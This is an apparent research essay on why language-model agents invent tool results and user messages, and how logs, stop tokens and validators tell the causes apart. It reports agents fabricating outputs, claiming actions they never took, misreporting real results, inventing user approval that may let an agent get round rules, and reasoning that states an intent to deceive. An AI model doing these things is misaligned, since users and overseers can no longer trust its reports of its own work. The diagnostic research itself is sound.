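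If this applies to Dwyer's flight search, the model could have treated "That's enough, thanks!" as the user's words because it sounds like a user, even in the middle of the assistant's message. The model would then have followed it as an instruction and later attributed it to Dwyer. Similarly, the model in MiroFish might have treated the invented block as tool output because it looked like tool output, which would have given it little reason to prefer the real result.

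Applying the probe results to overruns is an inference. The researchers tested reasoning text under user markers, but an invented message is user-like text under assistant markers. They also supplied the conversation, and a model might represent words differently when it has just generated them. The three percentages come from a single short conversation, and a probe measures what information the activations contain without showing whether the model uses it to decide what to do.

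Even if the inference holds, it would explain only why a model treats an invented message as real, not why it writes one. It also explains nathell's case less well than some others, because "Shall I commit this progress?" sounds much more like an assistant than a user. Style alone should have led the agent to identify the question as its own.

### Invented permission

One commenter on Young's post worried that inventing user messages could become a way for models to reconcile obedience with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Developers train agents both to follow instructions and to succeed at tasks, and these aims conflict when an agent can't succeed without breaking a rule. If the agent invents a message from the user saying that it may skip a failing test, it can break the rule and still appear obedient in the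 conversation.

This is a conjecture, and the reported cases give it little support. Several of the invented messages approved something the agent had just proposed, but "yes" is also the most predictable reply to an offer to commit some work, so ordinary prediction would produce many such approvals without any tendency to favor the agent's goals. The flight message, by contrast, was an instruction to stop before the agent had finished its task. The public cases are also a biased sample. As Dwyer pointed out, people may notice the bug only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad.

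Reinforcement learning could in principle create this tendency if attempts with an invented approval earn higher rewards than attempts without one. That would require training software that lets the model write a user's message, and scoring that either misses the violation or counts the invented approval as permission. There is no evidence that either happened with Claude. This explanation would be more credible if invented approvals were more common when a rule blocked the agent than when it was free to continue.

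Most readers of Dwyer's posts concluded that no one should give an agent so much access to live systems. Dwyer thought this missed the point, because users learn what kinds of mistakes an agent makes and decide how closely to watch it, and an agent that invents messages from them undermines that judgment. Both views have merit, since less access would have limited the damage but not fixed the fault. A confirmation prompt that accepts only a real keystroke would have blocked the deployment of the typo-ridden article, however convincing the invented message was, but Dwyer had switched those prompts off.

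## How this differs from ordinary hallucination and from other false claims about tools

Developers call an invented tool result, such as a made-up temperature, a hallucination, the same word they use when a chatbot gets someone's birthday wrong. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucination as a model confidently generating an answer that isn't true, and an invented temperature fits that definition. But the usual explanations of hallucination concern facts that a model never learned, and they only partly explain what happens when a model keeps generating after a tool call instead of waiting for the result.

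### Why models get facts wrong

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research behind that summary, connect writing true statements with recognizing them. A model that wrote only true statements could also tell them from false ones, so a model that confuses the two must sometimes write false ones. They prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's statements that are errors, and err_iiv is how often the same model misjudges statements from an even mix of valid ones and errors. |V|/|E| is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually small after the first stage of training. A person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If a model misjudged 10 percent of birthday statements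 and δ were zero, at least 19.7 percent of the birthdays it wrote would be wrong.

This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them, and it memorizes those that rarely appear in the text badly. Kalai and colleagues expect that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

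Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. The proposed fix is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

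p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 80 percent sure should decline.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, including those that determine whether it answers a question. Anthropic's summary of that work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that Claude has a circuit, on by default, that leads it to state that it lacks the information to answer. When a question concerns someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that represent known entities switch this circuit off. For an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stays on and Claude declines to answer.

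The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and Claude quite consistently claimed that he played chess. This is good evidence that the features help cause the answer. The same thing can happen naturally if Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person.

### A fact that was about to arrive

A model without a weather tool has no access to the current temperature in Mumbai, because the reading is newer than its training data. If it answers 28°C, that is an ordinary hallucination. No tool was going to return the real figure, and the model should have answered that the current temperature was unavailable.

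In an overrun, the model doesn't know the temperature either, but it has already written a correct request for it and would have received the reading if it had stopped generating. Teaching the model more facts about Mumbai or training it to admit ignorance would not fix this, since "I don't know" is the wrong response when a working tool is about to supply the answer.

Scoring that rewards guesses also explains less about invented tool results than about ordinary hallucination. Suppose the model's guess at the temperature is right 20 percent of the time and the tool is right 95 percent of the time. The model would score higher by using the tool, even on a test that never penalizes mistakes. Kalai and colleagues caution that access to search does not remove the incentive to guess, but they describe a case where the search has failed to produce a confident answer. A model that keeps generating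 past its tool call has not yet received a result to judge.

The circuit for familiar names doesn't explain overruns well either. A model that has just called get_weather has not obviously mistaken the temperature for something it knows. Once it has written "Observation:", a reading normally follows, so the model is unlikely to write that it doesn't know the temperature. This is an inference, since there appears to be no published circuit analysis of an overrun.

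The statistical account helps explain what the model invents. It writes 28°C rather than 3°C because it has learned something about Mumbai's climate. But it invents a reading at all because generation did not stop for the tool.

### Sorting false reports by the log

The sentence "It is 28°C in Mumbai" can reach the user in several ways. A log of what the model wrote and what the tools returned is enough to tell most of them apart.

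| What went wrong | Log for the Mumbai question | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a tool that does not exist | A call to "live_weather", then an error from the harness | Tries another tool, or answers 28°C anyway |
| Claim without a call | No call | Answers that get_weather shows 28°C |
| Call followed by an overrun | A call to get_weather, with an invented reading of 28°C in the same output | Answers 28°C |
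| Nothing usable returned | A call to get_weather, then an empty field from the service | Answers 28°C |
| Real result misreported | A call to get_weather, then 31°C from the service | Answers that get_weather shows 28°C |

Researchers usually divide these errors differently. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates factual errors in text from an agent's failures to stay faithful to its task and tools. Its tool-related categories are invented tool names or arguments and misread results. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) covers answers that a model writes after a tool has returned something. An overrun fits neither scheme well, because the call is correct and there is no result to misread.

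Sorting by the log also has a weakness, because the same log can have different causes. In the Gemini shell-command case, the log contained no command, either because the model never wrote one or because the software dropped it.

A call to a nonexistent tool is usually the least deceptive of these errors, since the harness can't run it and returns an error. It becomes a false report only if the model then tells the user that the missing tool returned a result. In *Model tries to call unknown function multi_tool_use.parallel*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers describe GPT models that sometimes wrapped their calls in a function of that name, which no one had given them. The calls inside the wrapper were apparently fine. One developer suspected that the wrapper was left over from training and wrote a short program to remove it, and the program had worked for months.

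### Claims of tool use without a call

*Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a forum post, reports 148 experiments on five models. Some tested whether models claimed to have used tools when they hadn't. The author asked for information such as the current weather in Tokyo, with and without tools available, then searched the answers for phrases like "I searched" and compared them with the calls the model had made.

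Qwen3 32B was asked for Apple's stock price but had no tool to look it up. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it needed a tool called get_stock_price, checked whether it had one, and wrongly concluded that it did. It then answered $193.67 without writing a tool call. Llama 4 replied to the same question that it couldn't access current prices.

The post's figures for false claims of tool use don't support its conclusion that Qwen3 failed and the Llama models passed. Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout had the same rate, 16.7 percent. Each condition had between 6 and 14 trials, so that is either one failure in six or two in twelve. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of 7.1 percent is one in fourteen. These samples are far too small to rank the models, though the stock price is a clear example of the behavior.

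Qwen3 did worse in a separate test of whether models obeyed an instruction not to search. The system message told it never to use the search tool, but it searched for the population of Tokyo anyway. This was disobedience rather than a false report, because the search was real.

A better-known case from 2025 involved o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version and found that it often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it said it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged such claims, the model tended to defend them with more invented details. Transluce suggested, as one possible reason, that the software did not pass the model's earlier reasoning on to later turns. If so, o3 could no longer read how it had reached an answer when a user asked, and may have made up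 a plausible story about running code instead.

Anthropic found similar false claims in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one in its internal activity. Although no tool was involved, the model likewise described the work that would normally produce such an answer. *The Reasoning Trap*, whose benchmark withheld the necessary tools, also counted claims of this kind.

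### When the tool returns nothing usable

A tool can also run but return nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* tests this case with 1,024 requests for exact values, such as a bank balance or a product's stock level. The requests cover 16 fictional company systems and eight kinds of failure. The harness forced the model to call the tool, then returned the same unusable result however often the model retried. Because the records were fictional, the model could not have known the answers from training.

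The main analysis used 688 of the requests, those in which the tool was supposed to provide the requested field. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a larger Gemini model judged its responses. The study counted a response as dishonest if it gave an unusable or invented value without a warning, or refused and blamed a policy or limitation that did not exist. With a typical developer's prompt, telling the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1 percent of responses were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned:

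| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | ok | 45.3 |
| A corrupted value, such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 23.3 |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6 |
| Data without the requested field | ok | 14.0 |
| No data | ok | 8.1 |
| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5 |
| A server error | error | 0.0 |
| A timeout | error | 0.0 |

The model always reported the failure when the tool returned an error. It gave false answers only when the tool reported success and the model had to notice that the value was missing. A developer could therefore have the harness check for empty or redacted fields and turn them into errors. The researchers expect this to work but did not test it.

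The overall rate probably overstates how often the model made up a value. If the tool returned "#Zx!!" and the model answered that the balance was #Zx!!, the study counted that as fabrication. The model was wrong to present the string as a balance, but it copied it from the tool, and a user would notice at once. Redacted and corrupted values, where the model had something to copy, account for about three-fifths of the dishonest responses. Empty results are closer to the Mumbai example, and the rate for those was 8.1 percent.

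The rate varied considerably with the prompt. Without the instruction to rely on the tool's value, it was 10.2 percent. With the standard prompt from CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, it was 24.7 percent, although that test replayed a single turn instead of running the full loop. The researchers examined the prompts of nine such frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do if a tool failed.

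They then compared three remedies on the same 688 requests. Adding an instruction to verify the result lowered the rate from 14.1 to 6.5 percent, and replacing the original instruction with one to verify lowered it to 4.5 percent. The most effective remedy told the model to begin with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and to choose FAILED if it had no usable value. This lowered the rate to 0.9 percent; 92 responses improved and one got worse.

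This prompt probably helps because it gives the model something definite to write in place of an answer. That fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess partly because tests don't reward any alternative. The same line also helped with the frameworks' own prompts, though less. On the eight systems held back for the final test, CrewAI's rate fell from 28.3 to 6.1 percent.

The benchmark contains only failed lookups, so it does not test whether the extra line would also make a model reject good data. Most of the detailed results come from one model, though three others showed similar differences between prompts.

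The status line would be much less useful against an overrun, because a model that has invented a reading of 28°C has a usable value in its context and could correctly follow the instruction by writing "retrieval_status: OK".

A related problem arises if a command produces some output before it fails. According to *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026), when Claude Code summarized a long session, it sometimes recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results. It then relied on the summary in later sessions without checking it. The output was real, but Claude Code had falsely reported that the command finished.

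### When the model changes a real result

Sometimes the model calls a tool and receives a real result, but misreports what the tool returned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes automated testing in which the model sometimes claimed that a tool had returned the expected answer when it had returned a surprising one. In one test, the correct answer to a math problem was 491, but the researchers had the tool return 492. Claude reported that the tool had returned 491.

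The first analysis revealed internal features connected with bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model had meant to deceive. They built an attribution graph, which maps how features inside the model influence one another and the next token. The graph showed two competing influences. The tool's result favored a number ending in 92, while the user's description of the program favored one ending in 91, which the model had worked out from that description before calling the tool. The second influence was stronger, so the model gave the number ending in 91.

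This suggests that the model did not deliberately misreport the tool's result. It had two numbers available and wrote the one it had computed itself. That number, 491, was the correct answer to the math problem, but a programmer testing the tool would have concluded that the tool worked.

After the model wrote the number, features related to deception and mistakes became active. A second method, which has a model describe such activity in words, produced descriptions of a deceptive response. When the researchers let Claude continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the model recognized the discrepancy after the fact. The replies are weaker evidence than the graph because a simulated user might question any answer. The whole analysis also centers on one example.

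A model can also misreport a real tool result by copying it incorrectly. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang ran 200 trials with an AI travel agent that received real flight data and presented it to the user. When the model rewrote the data, whether as a table or in a stricter format, 11 to 13 percent of the entries did not match the original. The mismatches included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, so not all of them were false. The remedy was to send the flight data straight to the user's screen alongside the model's text, which rules out copying errors because the model no longer copies the data.

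An overrun could involve a similar competition between a predicted value and a real one, as in MiroFish, where an invented block and the real result were in the same conversation. In the Opus 4.6 case, though, the log contained only 492, and the prediction never appeared as a tool result.

### Results invented in parallel batches

In late May 2026, Claude Code users began reporting that the newly released Opus 4.8 was inventing tool results. These reports are hard to classify, partly because they describe several different failures.

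Claude Code can run several tool calls from one response at the same time. If one call fails, Claude Code may cancel the others, and their results come back empty or as a cancellation notice. According to *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?*, a page that collects the bug reports, the model sometimes filled these gaps with the output it expected, and in one report it also filled them with a made-up user instruction. In another report, the model began describing results before the parallel tasks had finished.

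In *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week*, Yurukusa (2026) describes a model that told a user a flight cost $891 per person before its search had returned anything. The search then returned a price of about $645. Yurukusa calls the invented price roughly double the real one, but it was about 38 percent higher.

The Prompt Shelf (2026), a site for developers, describes a more damaging version in which the model changed code and published the changes based on parallel tasks that were still running. This account deserves less weight because the site's links to the bug reports lead to the wrong project.

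Whether these were overruns depends on when the harness gave control back to the model. If Opus 4.8 wrote the flight search and the $891 price in one uninterrupted output, it overran. But a harness can also start a long task, tell the model that the task is running, and let it continue with other work. If that happened here, the model could keep writing but should not have stated a price, and the failure would not be an overrun. It would be closest to the cases in which a tool returns nothing usable, except that the result was still pending.

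Most of the cancelled batches are probably not overruns. Anthropic's service requires a result for every call, so the model must have received something for each cancelled one, even if only an empty field or a notice. That again suggests a tool that returned nothing usable. If so, it matters whether the model received an empty field or a notice. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, a different model almost never gave a false answer after an explicit error but sometimes did after an empty result. A batch may also be harder to handle than a single failed call, because the real results make it easy to guess what the missing ones would have looked like.

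Other reports from the same weeks involve claims made without a call. Yurukusa describes a user who checked the raw log and found no record of a call the model said it had made. In another case, the model claimed to have published a software release and edited files, but the log contained no matching actions.

All of this is secondhand, and Yurukusa, who also maintains the page about invented results, sells a handbook on false claims by Claude Code. The most relevant bug report had 15 reactions from other users in early June, which suggests that more than one person had the problem but not how often it occurred. Users said that switching back to Opus 4.7 helped, though Yurukusa notes that there was no controlled test. Anthropic had announced that, in its own assessment, Opus 4.8 showed substantially less misaligned behavior than Opus 4.7. Both could be true, since a model can behave better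 overall and still handle cancelled calls badly.

### Is it all one process?

Someone could fairly object that these distinctions are artificial, because the language model is continuing the text in a plausible way in every row of the table. It has no separate mechanism for overruns, and 28°C is a likely continuation whether the tool is missing, slow or broken.

These errors have much in common. The model samples each token from the same kind of distribution in every case, and what it has learned about Mumbai always shapes the invented figure. Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring applies to any language model, with or without tools. Some improvements should also reduce more than one kind of error. A model that readily answers "I don't know" would probably make fewer claims without a tool call and invent fewer values after an empty result.

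Plausible continuation also produces correct answers. When the tool returns 31°C and the model reports 31°C, the model is continuing the text plausibly. Because the same process occurs in success and failure, it can't explain why a particular conversation went wrong. Explaining that requires finding what differed from the conversations that went right.

Each kind of failure involved a different factor. The settings file for gpt-oss-120b was missing a number from its list of stop tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, switching the status in the tool's response between "ok" and "error" moved the rate of false answers from zero to as much as 45 percent with the same weights. Opus 4.6 favored a number it had worked out earlier over the one the tool returned.

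A remedy for one of these problems does not fix the others either. Adding token 200012 to the list of stop tokens lets software halt after a gpt-oss tool call, but it would not have made Opus 4.6 report 492. Sending flight data directly to the screen prevents copying errors but does not help if the model never requests the data. If a developer responded to an overrun by training the model to express more doubt, the model might hedge about real results and still not stop.

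The objection is stronger for cases that fall between kinds. When a model invents a price in a parallel batch, it is hard to say whether this is an overrun or a response to an empty result, and the model's internal process may be much the same in both. A developer can still use the distinction to decide whether to look first at the stop condition or at how the harness reports unfinished calls.

### Whether the model is being dishonest

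Whether a model lied when it invented a tool result depends, by the usual definition of lying, on what it represented as true when it wrote the false statement. In a study of lie detection, for instance, Anthropic tested models in settings where they "generate statements they believe to be false". The terms "hallucination" and "overrun" don't describe what the model represented as true. Users who catch a model inventing a result often say that it lied, and replying that it only hallucinated doesn't settle whether they are right.

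By that definition, an overrun could be honest or dishonest. Suppose the model writes 28°C as a tool result and then tells the user that it is 28°C. If it treats the reading as real by then, as the work on role confusion suggests it might, the answer agrees with everything in its context. But the same text is closer to a lie if some part of the model still represents the reading as its own invention.

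The rates in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* don't show whether a model knew its response was false, even though the study calls the responses dishonest. The judge compared each response with what the tool returned and had no access to the model's internal state, so a model that misread an empty field as zero would count as dishonest.

The Opus 4.6 case provides more evidence about whether the model was dishonest. The attribution graph suggests that the 491 did not come from an intention to deceive, but later activity suggests that the model then represented its statement as false. It did not correct itself in the example. Whether this was dishonest depends on whether dishonesty includes leaving a mistake uncorrected after recognizing it, which the measurements can't establish.

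The story about a laptop brought o3 no obvious benefit, and a human programmer could truthfully have said the same thing. The story therefore looks more like a model continuing in a person's voice than like calculated deception, although training could also reward a model for claiming to have checked an answer.

Other cases look more deliberate. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, to carry out an algorithm exactly as written and report the result, which was beyond its ability. They argue that when an ordinary model falsely claims to have done such work, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a wish to please the user or deception. With o3-mini, they found that the reasoning text often revealed an intention to deceive. If a model writes that it can't do the calculation and will pretend otherwise, "hallucination" is plainly the wrong word.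 But reasoning text is incomplete evidence about what produces an answer, so the absence of a stated intention to deceive would not show that a model was honest.

A model's later apology is even less reliable. Yurukusa describes reports in which Opus 4.8 admitted inventing a result, promised not to do it again, and then invented another in the next turn. That would look like bad faith in a person, but a model's promise is a likely reply to a complaint, and writing it does not change the weights or repair the harness.

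## Experiments and checks that tell the explanations apart

A model's own explanation is poor evidence of why it invented a result, so a developer needs logs and controlled experiments. Gurram's experiment is probably the most informative so far, because it tested 13 models in the same harness and most runs left a full log of which calls ran.

### Thirteen models in one harness

Nine of the models were proprietary and four were open-weight, all from the 2023 to 2025 generations. They used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping in a ReAct loop at temperature 0. The prompt gave the tools' names and purposes but not their parameters. The harness had no stop sequence, and its parser checked for a final answer before checking for a call. Most of the tools always returned the same result for the same arguments, so Gurram could compute what a tool would have returned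 even if the call never ran.

Gurram measured fabrication in 200 runs per model, or 50 each for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini. A run counted as fabricated if the answer reported a tool's result or claimed a completed action even though no tool had returned anything. Gurram also used these runs for a second experiment, in which the harness changed one argument of the first call before running it. That change could not affect runs in which the harness ran no call.

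| Model | Runs with a tool call (%) | Runs with fabricated tool use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99 | 0.5 |
| o3-mini | 88 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40 | 14.5 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 42.5 |
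| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 38.5 |

The middle column excludes calls that the parser skipped because an answer followed in the same output. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary runs with no other call. A language model judged the 469 runs and classified 272 (58 percent) as containing fabricated tool use. The other answers were presumably placeholders, refusals or statements of what the model intended to do, which did not count as fabrication. GPT-4o-mini had 120 runs without a call but 29 fabrications. Counting invented results therefore understates how often models continued past a tool call.

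The model clearly matters, since GPT-4o called a tool in every run, while Gemini 2.0 Flash called one in 1 run out of 20 under the same conditions. Size does not explain the difference. Qwen2.5-7B called tools almost every time, while the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which Gurram ran in a compressed version, called them in 61 percent of runs.

The interface also affects how often a model calls tools. With native function calling, Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 93.5 percent of runs. But native function calling changes several things at once, including the call format and the token that ends a call, so this comparison does not show which change helped.

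The runs used a temperature of 0, so unlucky sampling can't explain the overruns. The most likely continuation after the call was more text. But two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagreed about 15 percent of the time on whether an answer was correct, so in some overruns, continuing and stopping may have been almost equally likely.

Simulated tools are also unlikely to be the reason the models overran. In a smaller pilot, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter. They fabricated tool use in 13.8 percent of the simulated runs and 11.6 percent of the real ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

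The comparisons are more reliable than the exact rates. The rule that detected fabrication was rarely wrong when it flagged a run, but it missed roughly a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged, so the rates in the table are lower bounds. The judge's figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 65.5 percent, is provisional until people have labeled the runs. The finding about 462 of 469 runs covers only the proprietary models, because the step-by-step logs of the open-weight runs no longer exist. All the main results come from one harness with an unusually permissive parser, and few current products work this way.

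### Why grading the answer misses the failure

Benchmarks often grade an agent by comparing its final answer with a reference text. In Gurram's benchmark, the references described the task instead of giving the answer. The reference for a weather question might be "Weather analysis for Mumbai". A text-matching rule accepted any answer that contained one of the first few longer words in the reference. If the true reading is 31°C, both "31°C in Mumbai" and the wrong answer "28°C in Mumbai" pass because they contain the word "Mumbai".

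Gurram replaced this rule with a validator that works from the log. It checks whether the right tools ran with the right arguments, whether any changes to stored data were correct, and whether the values in the answer match what the tools returned. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4 percent under text matching and 5.6 percent under the validator. The model ran no tool in 94 percent of them.

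The grading method also changed which models looked best. Text matching ranked GPT-4.1-mini first among seven models and o3-mini second to last, while the validator ranked o3-mini first. Grades from a panel of three language models, which compared answers with the same references, only partly matched the validator's.

Human annotators made the same mistake. Three of them graded 100 runs against the references and agreed closely, but their majority verdict differed from the validator's in 18 cases. In eight of these, the agent described a plausible result without running any tool. Gurram checked all 18 against the recomputed tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. Gurram did this checking alone and had developed the validator while looking at some of the same data, but the cases without any tool call are hard to dispute.

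Better references would help, since a reference of "31°C" would expose an answer of 28°C. But they would not show why the answer was wrong, and a model that kept generating past its tool call and happened to guess 31°C would still pass. The validator fails that guess because no tool ran.

Grading without the log can even make an overrun look like a strength. In the second experiment, the harness might replace London with Manchester in the model's call and return Manchester's weather. Gemini 2.0 Flash was wrong in 94.9 percent of runs without such changes and 95.4 percent with them. The rate barely moved because the model almost never used a tool, but an earlier version of the study had interpreted this stability as the model rejecting bad input.

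### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an assistant reports an invented temperature. The table gives what a developer should find under four explanations.

| Check | Software ignored a stop token | Model wrote no stop token | Model wrote no call | Model misreported a real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tokens | Stop token after the call, then more text | Call runs straight on into more text | No call | Call, stop token, real result |
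| Execution record | Usually none | Usually none | None | Present, with a different value |
| Forced stop at the call | Removes the failure | Removes the failure | No effect | No effect |
| Different interface | Helps if its stop list is complete | Often helps | May help | Probably little effect |
| Probability of the stop token after the call | High | Low | Cannot measure it | High |
| Surprising real result | Appears in the answer once the model halts | Appears in the answer once the model halts | Never reaches the model | May be missing from the answer |

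The early checks are easy to run, and often no others are needed. The later ones require more access to the model but can show why it kept generating instead of stopping for the tool.

### Raw tokens and execution records

The raw tokens show what the model wrote before any software removed markers or rearranged the text. The stop reason also helps. If a response contains a call to a developer's own tool but its stop reason is "end_turn", the model probably kept writing after the call.

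Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) investigated such a case with gpt-oss-120b in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. In their harness the model fixed 42 percent of the software bugs in a standard test, while OpenAI had reported 62 percent. The first clue came from the server's cache, which stores the part of a conversation already processed so the server can reuse it. Partway through some tasks the cache stopped matching, which suggested that the harness was sending back something different from what the model had generated. The raw tokens contained misplaced markers. In one output, a stray marker had become part of a tool's name, so the harness rejected the call. The model attributed the rejection to its own misuse of the tool and gave up on reading a file.

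The parsing errors disappeared once the server was corrected, and the score rose to 64.64 percent after Gupta and colleagues had the harness retry malformed outputs. They conclude that the fault lay in the server and not in the model's weights, but the evidence for this is less clear. The model may well have written the stray markers, which the server then turned into ordinary-looking calls. Gupta and colleagues also write that the model was more likely to misplace markers at the high temperature they used, and a retry samples a new output, which may not repeat the mistake.

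Although this was a parsing fault and not an overrun, it shows why developers should save the token IDs as the model generates them. The harness sent the conversation back as structured text, and the server converted it into tokens again. After that, a marker that had leaked into the text was a string of ordinary characters.

A well-formed call may have no result in the log because the harness skipped it by design. The harness in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) runs calls that a model writes after its reasoning, but never those inside it. Someone unaware of that rule could mistake a skipped call for a software fault.

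The next step is to look for each claimed result in a record that the harness or the tool made, not the model. Gurram's validator did this across thousands of runs. The developer has to match the value as well as the call, because in a case like MiroFish the tool ran and the invented data appeared alongside the real result. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that operate a chemistry simulator, uses the log to label whether the agent computed the correct value, whether that value appeared in a tool result the agent received, and whether the agent answered with it.

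Asking a language model to find the fault in the log is much less reliable. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could identify the step where an agent went wrong. The best model found the right step 41.1 percent of the time overall, but only 11.6 percent when the error was a hallucination about tool use.

No one appears to have published raw tokens for the Claude Code or Gemini reports, which is the main reason their causes remain uncertain.

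### Forcing a stop and changing the interface

Stopping generation at the tool call and running the real tool should prevent an overrun, but it should not help when the model never makes a call. The London example in Hugging Face's course is a small version of this test. Gurram suggests adding a stop sequence but did not run the models with one, so we don't know how many of the 462 overruns it would have prevented.

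*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models failed to stop at the word "Observation", although Mixtral handled the same prompt correctly. The developers added a prompt version that used "Response" instead and had the software choose the stop word for each model. They suspected that the models split the word into tokens differently, but did not test this or report how often the failure occurred.

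When failures are rare, a few clean reruns are weak evidence of a fix. If one call in 50 fails, it takes 149 clean calls in a row to bring the chance of seeing them without a fix below 5 percent. Replaying conversations that have already failed is a better test, because their failure rate is probably higher.

Changing the tool-calling format tests whether the format is part of the problem. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared native function calling with a format described only in the prompt. With more than 220 tools available, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 62.4 percent of tasks with the native format and 15.1 percent with the prompted one. With only the tools needed for each task, it solved 62.3 and 35.6 percent, respectively. The researchers report a hallucination rate above 70 percent with the prompted format, and the model frequently invented tool responses even though the prompt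 told it not to. GPT-5 scored about 68 percent with either format when it had only the tools needed for each task.

These results support Gurram's conclusion that overruns depend on the combination of model and interface. Lei and colleagues attribute Claude's trouble to a mismatch between their format and the one Claude learned in training. This is plausible, but they did not test it by trying a prompted format closer to Claude's own.

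Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, ran more closely matched comparisons on questions about molecules. In a plain-text loop, Qwen3-8B called a tool in 84 percent of runs, Llama 3.1-8B in 89 percent and Mistral-Small-24B in 90 percent. With native function calling, all three called one in every run. When the plain-text loop was changed to reject the first answer that came without a call, Qwen3-8B's rate rose to 99 percent and that of Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 50 to 77 percent, but Llama's barely changed.

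The researchers then put the tool's result directly in the prompt. All six models in the main comparison answered at least 98 percent of the molecule questions correctly, so their errors came mostly from not obtaining the result rather than from being unable to use it. The wording of the question could also suppress calls. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3 percent of runs when the instruction asked for the answer alone, and in at least 61 percent under every other wording. The study measured missed calls, not invented results, but the same comparisons would work for both.

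### Measuring the probability of stopping

Each run shows only whether the model stopped. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can learn much more by supplying the conversation up to the end of the tool call and reading the probability of the stop token there. If it is 0.55, the model stops at temperature 0 but is close to failing. The developer can then change one thing at a time, such as the prompt, the history or the training, and see how the probability changes.

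No published study appears to do this for stop tokens after tool calls. Such a study would show whether training a model on tool output makes it more likely to keep generating after a tool call, which earlier experiments with that training left open.

The closest work measures the start of a tool call rather than the end. *ASA* (2026) changed the internal activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, along a direction associated with the intention to use a tool. This raised the probability of the token that begins a call by about 5.5 percentage points, and reversing the direction lowered it by about the same amount. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a simple probe could detect from a model's activations whether a question required a tool, even when the model then failed to call one. A similar probe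 at the end of a call might show whether a model that keeps writing represents the call as finished, but no one seems to have tried this.

### Returning a surprising result

A tool result that the model already expects is a weak test of whether it uses what it receives. If the model expects 31°C and the tool returns 31°C, the answer looks the same whether it came from the tool or from a guess. A surprising result makes it possible to tell which source the model used, as in the Opus 4.6 case where the tool returned 492 and the model reported 491.

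Gurram's experiment with altered arguments is a larger version of this test. When the harness changed an argument and the calls ran without errors, the error rate rose from 26.3 to 71.0 percent. Most of these answers evidently depended on what the tool returned, even though it was the wrong city's weather or the wrong patient's record. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate hardly changed, as one would expect of a model that answers before any tool runs.

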